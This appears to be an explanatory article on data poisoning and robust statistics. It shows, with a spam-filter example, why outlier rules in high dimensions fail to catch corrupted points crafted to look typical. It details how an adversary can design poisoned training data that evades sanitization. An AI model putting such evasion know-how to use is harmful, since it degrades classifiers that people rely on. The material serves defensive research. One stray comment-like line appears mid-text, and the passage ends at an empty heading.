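# Why outliers are hard to define in high-dimensional data, and how individually plausible corrupted points can jointly distort a classifier

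## What does it mean for training data to be corrupted?

Machine-learning systems learn from examples. A spam filter, for instance, learns from emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate, and errors in those emails or their labels become errors in the filter. Some errors are accidental. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) mentions mistakes in assembling the data and wrong assumptions about where the data came from. Other errors are deliberate. In what security researchers call data poisoning, an adversary adds or changes training data to alter what a model learns. The first known poisoning attack dates from 2006 and targeted software that generates signatures for recognising computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST.

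An obvious response is data sanitization, which means removing anomalous-looking points before training on the rest. Statisticians have studied the underlying problem in the field of robust statistics since the 1960s, and they have good solutions for data that consist of single numbers. The problem is much harder when each data point consists of thousands of numbers. In *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) attribute this difficulty to the fact that corrupted points can't be identified one at a time, even when together they move the average a long way.

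### Vectors, means and spread

A learning algorithm receives each data point as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The dimension d is the number of entries in the list. For example, an email that contains "free" three times and "meeting" four times might become the vector (3, 4). Here d is 2, but a real filter would count thousands of words. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, so (3, 4) has length √(9 + 16) = 5. The distance between two points is the length of their difference. The mean of several points is the vector of their coordinate averages, so the mean of (3, 4) and (1, 0) is (2, 2). A class mean is the mean of all points with one label, such as spam.

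Spread takes a little more work. Take the four points (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), whose mean is (0, 0). The variance of a coordinate is its average squared deviation from the mean, which comes to 2.5 for both coordinates. The covariance of the two coordinates is the average product of their deviations, here 1.5. The covariance matrix Σ collects these numbers in a square table, with rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5). (Statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead of n, which makes no practical difference for large datasets.)

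We can also measure how widely the points spread along another line by choosing a direction u, a vector of length 1, and replacing each point x with the number u·x, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Along the diagonal through (1, 1), the four points become 2.83, −2.83, 0 and 0. Their variance is 4, which we could not see from either coordinate alone. Along the other diagonal, the variance is 1. The covariance matrix Σ gives the variance along any direction u as uᵀΣu.

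The standard Gaussian is the usual model of random noise. In one dimension it is the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and about 95% of its samples fall between −2 and 2. In d dimensions each coordinate is an independent draw from that curve, so a sample with d = 3 might be (0.4, −1.1, 0.7). The variance is 1 in every direction, including diagonals. If n samples have this noise around an unknown mean, their average will be about √(d/n) away from that mean. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics* notes that no other estimator does much better on clean data.

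### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier consists of a weight vector w and a threshold b. It predicts the positive class when w·x is greater than b and the negative class otherwise. The points where w·x equals b form the decision boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in higher dimensions. For example, a spam filter with spam as the positive class, w = (1, −1) and b = 0 gives the email (3, 4) a score of 3 − 4 = −1, which is below the threshold, so it lets the email through.

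A loss function measures how badly the classifier does on one labelled point, and training searches for the w and b with the smallest average loss. A common choice is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x − b)), where the label y is +1 or −1. If the email above was legitimate (y = −1), its loss is 0. If it was spam, its loss is 2, and training will tend to move the boundary to reduce that loss. Every training point counts equally in the average, whoever supplied it, so an adversary can influence w and b by supplying some of the points.

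### Three models of corruption

To prove anything about corrupted data, we have to specify what the corruption may look like. Three models of corruption are common in the literature, where ε denotes the contamination fraction, the share of the data that is corrupted.

In Peter Huber's 1964 model, each point comes from the clean distribution D with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution E with probability ε, so the whole dataset follows the mixture (1 − ε)D + εE. An adversary may choose E, but must do so without seeing the sample. The definition in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) allows the adversary to choose E with the learning algorithm in mind. The number of corrupted points is random, and *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out that Huber's model fixes only the expected number and sets no cap. With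 a million points and ε = 3%, the expected number is 30,000, and the actual number will typically differ from it by about 170.

A stronger adversary looks at the clean sample first and then adds points of any kind. Given n clean points, it may add εn/(1 − ε) more, which makes the corrupted share of the enlarged set exactly ε. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) identifies this as the model security researchers usually mean by data poisoning. It fits a spammer attacking a filter that keeps retraining on its users' mail, because the spammer can send any number of emails but cannot delete anyone else's.

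The strongest of the three adversaries can also delete points. In what Diakonikolas and Kane call the strong contamination model, the adversary inspects n clean samples, removes up to εn of them and replaces them with arbitrary points. The corresponding model for labeled data is called nasty noise, and its adversary may corrupt labels as well. When the goal is to estimate a mean, deleting points usually does less harm than adding them. As *Introduction to Robust Statistics* explains, removing one point can shift an average far only if the clean data already contained an extreme value, whereas adding one can shift it by any amount.

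An adversary who sees the sample before corrupting it sometimes has a large advantage over one who must commit in advance. Blanc and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that flips many coins and reports whether the number of heads is a multiple of 100. An adversary who sees the flips can determine the answer by changing at most fifty of them, while one who commits in advance can barely alter the odds. But Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that this advantage can always be removed by collecting a larger sample, letting the adversary corrupt it, and running the algorithm on a random part of it. They conclude that keeping a dataset secret adds little robustness. The result shows what is possible in principle, since the proof needs a sample that grows like n⁴, where n is the original sample size, so a million points would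 become something like 10²⁴. Some increase in sample size is unavoidable. They cite a problem of testing a Gaussian's mean that takes n samples against an adversary who adds points without seeing the data, and at least about n^(4/3) against one who sees it first.

These models are useful only with an assumption about the clean data. Without one, a point far from the rest could be an attack or a rare but genuine example, and no procedure could tell which. The corrupted share must also stay below one half. Otherwise the adversary can imitate a different clean dataset so well that no procedure could tell which one is real.

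### What the adversary knows and wants

Security researchers often assume an adversary who knows everything. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), for example, grants the attacker the training data, the model architecture and the parameter values at every step of training. Vassilev and colleagues call such attacks white-box, a term that also covers attacks by someone who knows which defence is in place. They acknowledge that the assumption is very strong and that attacks made with little or no knowledge are the most practical. Researchers make the assumption anyway because a defence that holds against the worst case also holds against weaker attacks and accidental corruption. A sanitization rule that works only while attackers don't know about it offers little protection once somebody publishes it. Attackers without access to the real model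 can still design poisoned data against a substitute they build themselves, then transfer it to the real one, which Vassilev and colleagues describe as the most popular method in that situation.

Attackers also differ in their goals. An availability attack, also called untargeted, raises the overall error rate until the model is no longer worth using. In an early example, attackers trained a spam filter on spam stuffed with words from ordinary correspondence, so that it began to block legitimate mail. A targeted attack changes the prediction on a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest unchanged. A backdoor attack changes the prediction on any input that carries a particular mark, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. Availability attacks are usually noticeable because accuracy drops on any clean test set. But by then the model has already learned from the poisoned data, and a defender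 would rather catch it before training.

### One wild value in one dimension

Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, give an example with five measurements of the same length: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28. Their mean is 6.29. If someone misplaces a decimal point and records the fourth value as 63.1, the mean jumps to 17.65, which is far from all five measurements. A larger error would move the mean further, without limit.

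The median is the middle value once the numbers are in order. It was 6.28 before the slip and stayed 6.28 afterwards. It would be the same if the wrong entry had read six million, because a wild value counts as just one more number on the high side, however large it is. Statisticians express this difference between the mean and the median through the breakdown value, the smallest share of the data one must replace to move an estimate arbitrarily far. With n data points, it is 1/n for the mean and about one half for the median.

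The median does move a little. Suppose 3% of a large sample is corrupted, all of it far to the right, and the clean 97% follows a one-dimensional standard Gaussian. Then 51.5% of the clean points lie below the overall median, which puts it 0.04 above the true centre. No method can reduce this kind of error to zero, however much data it uses. Diakonikolas and Kane show that this is because an adversary can take two Gaussians whose means differ by an amount proportional to the corrupted fraction ε and contaminate each so that the results are identical. Still, 0.04 is a small error, and a simpler remedy does nearly as well: discarding the few most extreme values at each end and averaging the rest.

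Two natural ways to extend this to vectors are to take the median of each coordinate and to discard the points farthest from the centre and average the rest. Both are easy to compute and protect against an extreme value, although the usual high-dimensional medians lose accuracy as the dimension d grows.

### A running example

For example, suppose the data has d = 10,000 dimensions and two classes, positive and negative. A clean positive point is μ + z and a clean negative point is −μ + z, where μ is a fixed vector of length 2 and z is standard Gaussian noise drawn independently for each point. The class means are therefore 4 apart, and their midpoint is the origin.

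On clean data, the best possible classifier predicts the positive class whenever μ·x is greater than 0. Its decision boundary passes through the origin at right angles to μ. Along the direction of μ, positive points have mean 2 and variance 1, so the classifier misclassifies one only when the noise in that direction falls below −2. This happens with probability 2.3%, and by symmetry the error rate is the same for the negative class.

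The training set holds 1,000,000 points per class. If all of them were clean, each estimated class mean would be off by about √(10,000/1,000,000) = 0.1, and a classifier built from these estimates would have an error within 0.01 percentage points of the best possible. But only 970,000 of the positive points are clean. The adversary has seen them and adds the other 30,000, all labelled positive, so ε is 3% of the positive class and 1.5% of all the data. The adversary also knows μ, the training method and the defence, and wants to raise the overall error.

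If nobody checked the data, the adversary would need only one of those 30,000 points. Placing it four million units from the positive mean, in the direction of the negative class and far beyond it, would move the estimated positive mean by 4, onto the negative mean. But that point would be as obvious an outlier as the 63.1, and the simplest check would remove it, so the adversary does better to use all 30,000 and make each one look ordinary.

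## Why do ordinary points in high dimensions lie far from the mean?

Ordinary points in high dimensions lie far from the mean because small deviations in many coordinates add up. In the running example, each of the 10,000 coordinates of a clean point usually lies within 2 of the matching coordinate of its class mean, but the whole point lies about 100 away from the mean.

### The shell

The distance of a clean point from its class mean is ‖z‖, the length of the noise vector z. Its square is the sum z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d². Each term has mean 1, since that is the variance of a standard Gaussian coordinate. The fourth power of such a coordinate averages 3, so each term has variance 3 − 1 = 2. The means add, and so do the variances, because the terms are independent. The squared distance therefore has mean d and variance 2d. With d = 10,000, its mean is 10,000 and its standard deviation is √20,000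 ≈ 141.

To get from squared distances to distances, we can use the identity

‖z‖ − √d = (‖z‖² − d) / (‖z‖ + √d).

The denominator is close to 2√d = 200, so a deviation of 141 in the squared distance becomes a deviation of about 0.7 in the distance. As d grows, the numerator and denominator both grow like √d, so the standard deviation stays near 0.7 while the distance itself keeps growing. Nearly all samples therefore lie in a thin shell around the mean, with a radius of about √d. Wegner (2021), in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*, checked this by drawing 100 random points in each of several dimensions. For d = 10,000, their distances from the mean averaged 100.03 with a variance of 0.52, and for d = 1,000,000 they averaged 1000.03 with a variance of 0.44.

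A standard deviation describes typical points, but a training set with a million points will also contain unusual ones. Concentration inequalities limit how unusual they can be. Wegner proves that, for any t between 0 and √d,

P( |‖z‖ − √d| ≥ t ) ≤ 2·exp(−t²/16).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on d. For t = 10 it is about 0.4%, which is a very cautious bound, since 10 is fourteen standard deviations. A sharper version appears in lecture slides by Hsu, in *High-dimensional Gaussians*. For any small δ, each of these two bounds fails with probability at most δ:

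‖z‖² ≤ d + 2√(d·ln(1/δ)) + 2·ln(1/δ) and ‖z‖² ≥ d − 2√(d·ln(1/δ)).

If we set δ to one in a hundred million and add up the chances of failure over all 970,000 clean positive points, we find that, with probability at least 98%, they all lie between 95.6 and 104.4 from the positive mean. A rule that discards distant points must keep clean points this far away, so its cut-off must grow with √d, as the University of Washington's *Lecture 3* (2025) points out.

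### Why no point lies near the mean

Samples lie in this shell even though the Gaussian's density is highest at the mean. The logarithm of the density is −‖z‖²/2 plus a constant. At a typical point ‖z‖² is about d, so the density at the mean is greater by a factor of about e^(d/2). For d = 10,000 that is e^5000, a number with more than 2,000 digits. In a 2017 case study for the statistical software Stan, Bob Carpenter drew 10,000 samples in 256 dimensions and found a median log density of −363, compared with −235 at the mean, a difference of 128, or d/2.

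But density is probability per unit of volume, and there is hardly any volume near the mean. The volume of a ball of radius r is proportional to r^d. If we shrink the radius from 100 to 50 in 10,000 dimensions, the density at the edge rises by a factor of about 10^1629, while the volume falls by a factor of about 10^3010. Because the volume falls by far more than the density rises, the chance that a sample lands within 50 of the mean is below 10^−1380. To find the most likely distance, we multiply the density by the surface area at radius r, which gives r^(d−1)·exp(−r²/2) up to a constant. This product peaks at r = √(d − 1), or 99.995 in the running example.

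Carpenter gives an analogy with 100 trials that each succeed with probability 80%. The most likely single sequence is 100 successes, which is about a trillion times as likely as any particular sequence with 80 successes. But there are about 5 × 10²⁰ sequences with 80 successes and only one with 100. In a million simulated runs, the highest number of successes was 96. Like the sequence of 100 successes, a point at the mean of a high-dimensional Gaussian is extremely unusual as a whole because it has the most likely value in every coordinate.

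### Independent noise vectors are nearly perpendicular

For two clean points with noise vectors z and z′, the dot product z·z′ is a sum of d terms, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so it has mean 0 and standard deviation √d = 100. The cosine of the angle between the vectors is z·z′ divided by both lengths, or roughly 100/(100 × 100) = 0.01 in size, so the angle is typically within about half a degree of 90°.

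The University of Edinburgh's *Lecture 4* (2019) explains the same fact geometrically. A standard Gaussian looks the same from every direction, so we can rotate the coordinate system until z points along the first axis, and the coordinates of z′ will still be independent draws from the bell curve. Only the first coordinate of z′ lies along z, and it is usually between −2 and 2. The other 9,999 are perpendicular to z and supply nearly all of the length of z′.

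This holds for almost any pair. A million points form about half a trillion pairs, and even the most extreme angle among them should be only about 4° from 90°. The argument also works if we replace z with a fixed vector such as μ, so although the noise of a clean point has length 100, its component along the direction that separates the classes is typically only about 1.

### A signal of 2 in noise of 100

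In the running example, each class mean lies 2 units from the midpoint between the classes, and the noise has a typical length of 100. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore 2/100, or 0.02. The class accounts for only about 4 parts in 10,000 of a data point's squared distance from the midpoint.

Despite this low ratio, someone who knows μ can use the best classifier, which is right 97.7% of the time. The difficulty is finding the direction of μ in 10,000 dimensions.

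Averaging recovers the signal because the signals all point in the same direction, while the noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another. The signals in n positive points add up to a vector of length 2n. The squared lengths of the noise vectors roughly add, so the total noise has length about 100√n. Dividing by n leaves a signal of length 2 and noise of length about 100/√n. These lengths are about equal at n = 2,500.

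To see what this means for classification, suppose we average n clean points from each class and assign a new point to the class with the nearer average. A calculation for the running example gives these accuracies:

| Points averaged per class | Length of the noise in each average | Accuracy on new points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 51.8% |
| 100 | 10 | 70.6% |
| 2,500 | 2 | 94.9% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 97.0% |
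| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 97.7% |

With perfect averages, most of the noise cancels when we compare a point's distances from the two means. A new positive point μ + z has squared distance ‖z‖² from the positive mean and ‖z‖² + 4μ·z + 16 from the negative mean. Subtracting removes the large term ‖z‖² and leaves 16 + 4μ·z. Since 4μ·z has a standard deviation of only 8, the positive mean is nearer unless the noise along μ falls below −2. The two distances are typically about 100 and 100.08, so either one alone is of little use for classifying the point.

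This cancellation depends on the averages having little noise of their own. An adversary can add points that all deviate from the mean in the same direction, which random points are unlikely to do, and averaging doesn't reduce a deviation they share.

### Why comparing two points fails

The comparison between individual points in the first row of the table does barely better than guessing. Two points of the same class differ by z − z′. Each coordinate of this difference has variance 2, so the squared distance between the points averages 2d = 20,000. The square of each coordinate has variance 8, so the squared distance has a standard deviation of √80,000 ≈ 283. The distance is about 141, with a standard deviation of 1. In Wegner's simulation at this dimension, the average distance was 141.50.

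If the points belong to different classes, they differ by 2μ + z − z′. The vector 2μ has length 4 and is nearly perpendicular to the noise, so it adds 4² = 16 to the expected squared distance, raising it from 20,000 to 20,016. This increase is about 6% of one standard deviation, so a positive point's nearest neighbour in the training set is only slightly more likely to be positive than negative.

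Pairwise distances begin to reveal the two classes when the distance between the class means, Δ, is comparable to d^(1/4). This is because belonging to different classes adds Δ² to the squared distance between two points, while the random variation in that squared distance is proportional to √d. In the running example, d^(1/4) is 10 and Δ is 4. Requiring that the two shells not overlap would give a much larger threshold of 2√d, or 200, but Hsu notes that this reasoning ignores near-perpendicularity.

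The exact multiple of d^(1/4) depends on how many mistakes we can accept. Wegner drew 100 points from each of two Gaussians in 10,000 dimensions, picked one point at random, and assigned the 100 nearest points to the same class. This classified 85% of the points correctly when the means were 25 apart and 98% when they were 30 apart. To get every comparison among n points right, Hsu requires Δ to exceed a constant times (d·log n)^(1/4) + log n.

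The d^(1/4) threshold applies to comparisons that use all the coordinates at once, and methods that use the whole dataset can do better. *Polynomial Learning of Distribution Families* lists the separation that successive algorithms needed to sort unlabelled points into their Gaussians: √d for Dasgupta's algorithm of 1999, d^(1/4) for two algorithms from 2000 and 2001, and k^(1/4) for one by Vempala and Wang from 2002, where k is the number of Gaussians. The last of these doesn't grow with the dimension. Vempala and Wang first use the whole dataset to find a few directions along which the points spread most, and then compare points only along those. In the running example, the two clean classes together have variance 5 along μ and 1 in every perpendicular direction, a difference that can be detected from a million points but not from any single pair.

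### Correlated coordinates and effective dimension

So far the coordinates of the noise have been independent, which is rarely true of real data. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, and emails about money tend to share a vocabulary. Still, real data can have no points near the mean even with far fewer than 10,000 dimensions. Vowels (2023), in *Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal*, recounts how Gilbert Daniels looked for the "average man" among 4,063 men in a US Air Force study published in 1952. Daniels found nobody close to average on all ten body measurements, such as stature and sleeve length, although such measurements are correlated. This supports the claim about the mean more than the claim about a thin shell, because even with ten independent Gaussian coordinates, distances from the mean average 3.1 with a standard deviation of 0.7, more than a fifth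 of the average distance.

How thin the shell is depends on how many directions share the variance. A standard measure of this is the effective dimension

r = tr(Σ) / λ_max.

Here tr(Σ) is the trace of the covariance matrix, which is the sum of the variances of all coordinates. Its largest eigenvalue, λ_max, is the largest variance along any direction. Standard Gaussian noise has variance 1 in every direction, so r equals d. For the four points used to introduce the covariance matrix, the trace was 5 and the largest variance was 4, so the effective dimension was only 1.25.

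For Gaussian data with covariance Σ, we can rotate the coordinates to make them independent, with variances λ₁, λ₂, …, λ_d. The squared distance from the mean then has mean tr(Σ) and variance 2(λ₁² + … + λ_d²), which is at most 2·λ_max·tr(Σ). Its standard deviation is therefore at most √(2/r) times its mean, where r = tr(Σ)/λ_max. This bound is 1.4% of the mean when r = 10,000, but 45% when r = 10, which is too loose to guarantee that most points lie in a thin shell. Hsu gives a corresponding concentration inequality in which r plays the role of d.

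Even weak correlations can greatly reduce the effective dimension r. Suppose each coordinate in the running example still has a variance of 1 but has a correlation of 0.1 with every other coordinate, as might happen if the overall brightness of an image varied a little. The variance along the direction in which all coordinates rise together becomes about 1,001, and r falls from 10,000 to 10. Distances from the mean now range from about 95, for an image of average brightness, to about 114, for one whose brightness is two standard deviations from average. There are still no images near the mean, because the other 9,999 directions contribute about 9,000 to every squared distance. If the correlation were 0.9, distances would range from about 32 to 192, and the points would hardly form a shell. A low effective dimension also makes deviations from the mean less close to perpendicular, since two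 bright images deviate in a similar direction.

Rescaling every direction to variance 1 restores the shell for Gaussian data, provided that we know the covariance matrix. Data that aren't Gaussian may not lie in a single shell even after rescaling. Suppose half the clean points carry the noise vector 0.5z and the other half 1.32z, a crude model of short and long emails. The variance is still about 1 in every direction and the effective dimension is still 10,000. But the points lie in two shells, at distances of about 50 and 132 from the mean, because each factor scales all coordinates together. The noise vectors remain nearly perpendicular, since changing their lengths doesn't change their directions.

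## Why does no single definition of an outlier work in high dimensions?

In 1980 the statistician Douglas Hawkins described an outlier as an observation that deviates so much from the others that one suspects a different mechanism produced it. An older definition by Frank Grubbs, which Vowels quotes, mentions only the deviation. Both definitions make 63.1 an outlier among the five length measurements, because it is far from the other values and came from a different mechanism, a misplaced decimal point.

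The choice of definition matters a lot in high dimensions because a corrupted point need not lie any farther from the rest of the data than a clean one. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019) defines an outlier as a point that came from a different process than most of the data. A defender wants to know which points these are, but nobody can observe the process that produced a point. The defender sees only a vector of, say, 10,000 numbers for each point, and needs a definition that refers only to such vectors.

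Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that if we call 5% of a distribution outliers, we can choose that 5% in infinitely many ways. For a bell curve, we could take both tails, one tail or a narrow strip in the middle. All three would contain 5% of the probability, so we need some other reason to prefer the tails.

We can compare definitions by trying them all on one corrupted group. Suppose the adversary in the running example moves all 30,000 corrupted points 10 units from the positive mean in a shared direction v, then adds to each its own random noise of length 99.5, perpendicular to v. Since 10² + 99.5² is about 10,000, every corrupted point is about 100 from the positive mean, like a typical clean point. The defender could find the group immediately if they knew v, because clean points have variance 1 along v and practically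 never deviate by 10, but they don't know v and have 10,000 dimensions to search.

### Distance from the mean

The simplest definition calls x an outlier if its distance from the mean exceeds a cut-off c. But clean points typically lie farther from the mean as the number of dimensions d grows, so c has to grow too. In one dimension, a cut-off of 5 standardized units flags fewer than one clean point in a million, but in 50 dimensions it flagged all 1,000 Gaussian points that Rick Wicklin simulated for SAS's *The curse of dimensionality*.

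For Gaussian data, the squared distances follow a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom. Wicklin uses this to set c so that it flags 2.5% of clean points in any dimension. In the running example, that cut-off is about 101.4. It removes about 24,000 of the 970,000 clean positive points and none of the 30,000 corrupted ones, so the corrupted share rises from 3% to 3.1%.

A lower cut-off would only remove more clean points along with the corrupted ones. *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation* explains that all points at distance about √d from the mean are equally likely, so we can't safely remove any of them. The chapter uses a very loose cut-off as a first step, discarding points more than 10√d from the coordinate-wise median. This removes almost no clean data and would catch the single point four million units away, but few other corrupted points.

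### Low density

Another definition calls x an outlier if its probability density p(x) is below some threshold λ. For a standard Gaussian, density depends only on distance from the mean and decreases with it, so this rule is equivalent to the distance rule and misses the corrupted group too. It also treats the mean as the least outlying point, although in high dimensions samples almost never lie near it.

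Density is more useful for data with a complicated shape, such as several separate clusters. Researchers have trained neural networks to estimate the density of images, but these models have often detected anomalies poorly. Le Lan and Dinh cite several studies in which models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, failed to flag pictures of house numbers as anomalies.

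One explanation is that the networks estimate the density badly. Le Lan and Dinh argue that a perfect estimate could fail as well, because density depends on the coordinates we use. For example, suppose we have many squares whose sides are evenly distributed between 0 and 10 cm. If we describe each square by its side, they all have the same density. If we describe it by its area, a 9 cm square has only one ninth of the density of a 1 cm square, because the same small change in the side changes the area nine times as much. In general, for an invertible change of coordinates f,

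p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|,

where |det J(x)| is the factor by which f stretches volume near x.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that stretching a single coordinate can give the points almost any ranking by density. Keeping the overall distribution fixed doesn't prevent this. In two or more dimensions, for any two points, there is a continuous, invertible map that exchanges their densities and leaves a Gaussian unchanged. The proof first maps the distribution to a uniform one, where every point has the same density. It then rotates a ball containing the two points so that they trade places, with the angle of rotation falling to zero at the edge of the ball, and maps everything back.

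Another example uses an image of 15,625 coloured pixels. Nearly all are close to black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A density rule flags only the dark grey pixels, even though the white specks look like the anomalies against the black background. The black pixels are spread over a thousand times as large a range of colour values as the white ones, so the two groups have the same density despite their different numbers.

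It isn't obvious how much this matters for poisoned data. The maps in the proofs are contrived, and Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely tamper with inputs to confuse a density model. The defender can also choose the coordinates. Some density rules may therefore still work, but their results depend on coordinates (pixels, word counts, the output of some network) that people usually choose for other reasons.

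One solution is to score points by the ratio p(x)/q(x), where q is a second distribution describing the anomalies we expect. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. In the running example, a q centred on the corrupted group would identify all 30,000 points, but we would have to know v already to write q down.

### Typicality

A third definition treats unusually high density as suspicious too. The entropy H of a distribution is the average value of −log p(x). A point is typical if

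|log p(x) + H| ≤ τ

for some tolerance τ, and an outlier otherwise. For a standard Gaussian with mean m, the expression inside the bars equals (d − ‖x − m‖²)/2, so the rule simply checks whether the point lies in the shell.

Typicality corrects the mistake about the mean. Vowels tested it on 1,400 points in 20 dimensions, including 15 placed very close to the mean. It flagged all 15 as outliers, while a robust version of the distance rule flagged none of them.

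The corrupted group still passes, because its members have ‖x − m‖² = 10,000 = d, which makes the expression zero and the points as typical as possible. Le Lan and Dinh give a version of the definition for a whole batch of points, which compares their average log density with −H, but the group passes that too because the average of 30,000 zeros is zero. Even 30,000 copies of one point on the shell would pass, since for a Gaussian the rule depends only on distance from the mean.

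### Distance to the nearest neighbours

We can also define outliers without a mean or a density, by looking at the points nearby. Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012), in *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, a conference tutorial, review three versions:

- A point is an outlier if at most a share π of the other points lie within a radius r of it.
- A point's outlier score is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour.
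- The local outlier factor compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. To estimate the density around a point, we take the reciprocal of its average distance to its k nearest neighbours, after some smoothing. The factor is the average of the neighbours' densities divided by the point's own. It is about 1 where the data are evenly dense and larger for an isolated point.

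The difficulty with all three is that in high dimensions the distances between points are nearly equal. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, give a condition under which this happens. Pick a query point and measure its distance to a random data point, raised to some fixed power and divided by its average value. If the variance of this quantity goes to zero as the dimension grows, then for a fixed number of data points and any ε > 0 (here just a small number),

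P( D_max ≤ (1 + ε)·D_min ) → 1,

where D_min and D_max are the distances to the nearest and farthest data points. The condition holds for independent coordinates and also for some kinds of correlated ones. In simulations, the effect appeared with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions.

In the running example, a typical clean positive point should be about 137 from its nearest neighbour and about 146 from the farthest of the million positive points. This narrow range makes it very hard to choose a radius. With π = 1%, a radius of 137 flags nearly every clean point and a radius of 142 flags hardly any. Adjusting the radius doesn't make the corrupted group easier to find, because a corrupted point's nearest neighbour is also about 137 away.

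An adversary can make corrupted points look even more normal by putting them close together. If all 30,000 lay within 1 unit of one another, each would have a k-th-neighbour distance below 1, and by that measure they would be the least suspicious points in the dataset. Their local outlier factor would be about 1, since their neighbours are in equally dense surroundings. A defender could search for near-duplicates, but that would miss the group we started with, which contains none.

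### How much does concentration matter?

Beyer and colleagues found that nearest neighbours can still be meaningful in high dimensions. Their condition for distances to become nearly equal fails when all the coordinates are copies of one another, because the data then lie on a line. It can also fail when the data form well-separated clusters and the query point belongs to one of them, although the points within that cluster are still hard to tell apart by distance.

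Zimek and colleagues go further and argue that concentration by itself isn't the main problem. In their survey from the same year, *A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data*, they criticize the habit of lumping several different difficulties together as the "curse of dimensionality". Their tutorial gives the example of a point that lies two standard deviations from the mean in every coordinate. In one dimension, about 5% of clean points are at least that far out. In 10,000 dimensions, the point lies 200 from the mean, while clean points lie about 100 from it, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Each additional coordinate adds evidence, so this kind of outlier becomes easier to find as the dimension grows.

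Zimek and colleagues concluded that irrelevant coordinates make outliers hard to detect because they can hide the deviation. They added an outlier to 100,000 points in 100 dimensions and varied the number of coordinates in which it deviated, leaving the rest random. In the running example, if a point deviates by two standard deviations in k coordinates, its expected squared distance from the mean rises by 3k, while the standard deviation of the squared distance is about 141. To stand out by five of these standard deviations, the point has to deviate in about 240 of the 10,000 coordinates.

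Many real anomalies involve only a few attributes. A reader of Wicklin's article gives the example of a widowed twelve-year-old in a population survey. Neither the age nor the marital status is strange, but the combination is. If the survey also recorded thousands of other attributes, ordinary variation in them would outweigh the strange pair in any overall distance. Charu Aggarwal's *High Dimensional Outlier Detection Survey* describes this as masking and dilution by noise, and recommends looking for outliers in small sets of attributes. But the number of such sets grows exponentially with the number of attributes, and Zimek and colleagues warn that if we try enough of them, we will find one that makes any given point look abnormal.

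Ranking points by outlier score is different from classifying them as outliers. Even when all the scores are nearly identical, the true outliers may still have the highest ones, so the ranking can be good even though no threshold clearly separates outliers from the rest.

I think the reply is right about accidental corruption, where a broken sensor or a wrong file format typically changes many coordinates by a lot. — 

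An adversary can choose a smaller change. If the direction v is spread evenly over all the coordinates, the corrupted group deviates in each by only 0.1 standard deviations. This adds 100 to each squared distance, which is less than one standard deviation of that quantity, and the adversary can cancel the increase by making the noise half a percent shorter.

### Distance scaled by the covariance

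Distance from the mean treats every direction alike, although real data vary more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by dividing the deviation in each direction by the spread in that direction:

M(x) = √( (x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m) ).

The Mahalanobis distance can expose an unusual combination of two correlated coordinates even when neither value is unusual alone. But we have to estimate the mean m and the covariance matrix Σ from data that include the outliers. The outliers inflate the estimated spread, which can hide them, an effect statisticians call masking.

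With the wrong value, 63.1, included, the five length measurements have a mean of 17.65 and a standard deviation of 25.4, so 63.1 lies only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean. A larger error would not stand out more by this measure, because no value in a set of five can lie more than 1.79 standard deviations from the mean.

The same thing happens in the running example. The corrupted group raises the variance along v from 1 to about 3.9, which reduces the group's scaled deviation in that direction from 10 to 4.9. Even if the adversary moved the group a million units along v, the variance would grow with it and keep the scaled deviation below 5.7. The square of 5.7 is about 32, which is negligible next to the combined contribution of the other 9,999 directions, so the scaled distance would remain close to 100. The group would pass this rule, although the unscaled distance rule would catch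 it easily.

Robust estimates of the covariance reduce masking. The minimum covariance determinant method, which Vowels used in the 20-dimensional test, searches for a subset of the data whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, and estimates the mean and spread from that subset. This would expose a group a million units away, but not the original group, whose members lie 100 from the mean even when we measure distance with the exact clean covariance.

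*Learning Confidence Ellipsoids and Applications to Robust Subspace Recovery* (2025) studies ellipsoids that contain a chosen share of the data in as little volume as possible, and notes that such problems become computationally difficult in high dimensions. Treating every point outside such an ellipsoid as an outlier would be a poor way to find corrupted points here, because halving one of the 10,000 axes only halves the volume, while shortening all of them by 1% divides it by more than 10⁴³. Leaving out clean points that lie slightly farther from the center can therefore reduce the volume much more than leaving out a group that deviates in one direction. For example, the smallest sphere around the positive mean that holds 97% of the positive points leaves out 30,000 clean points and no corrupted ones.

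### Extreme along some direction

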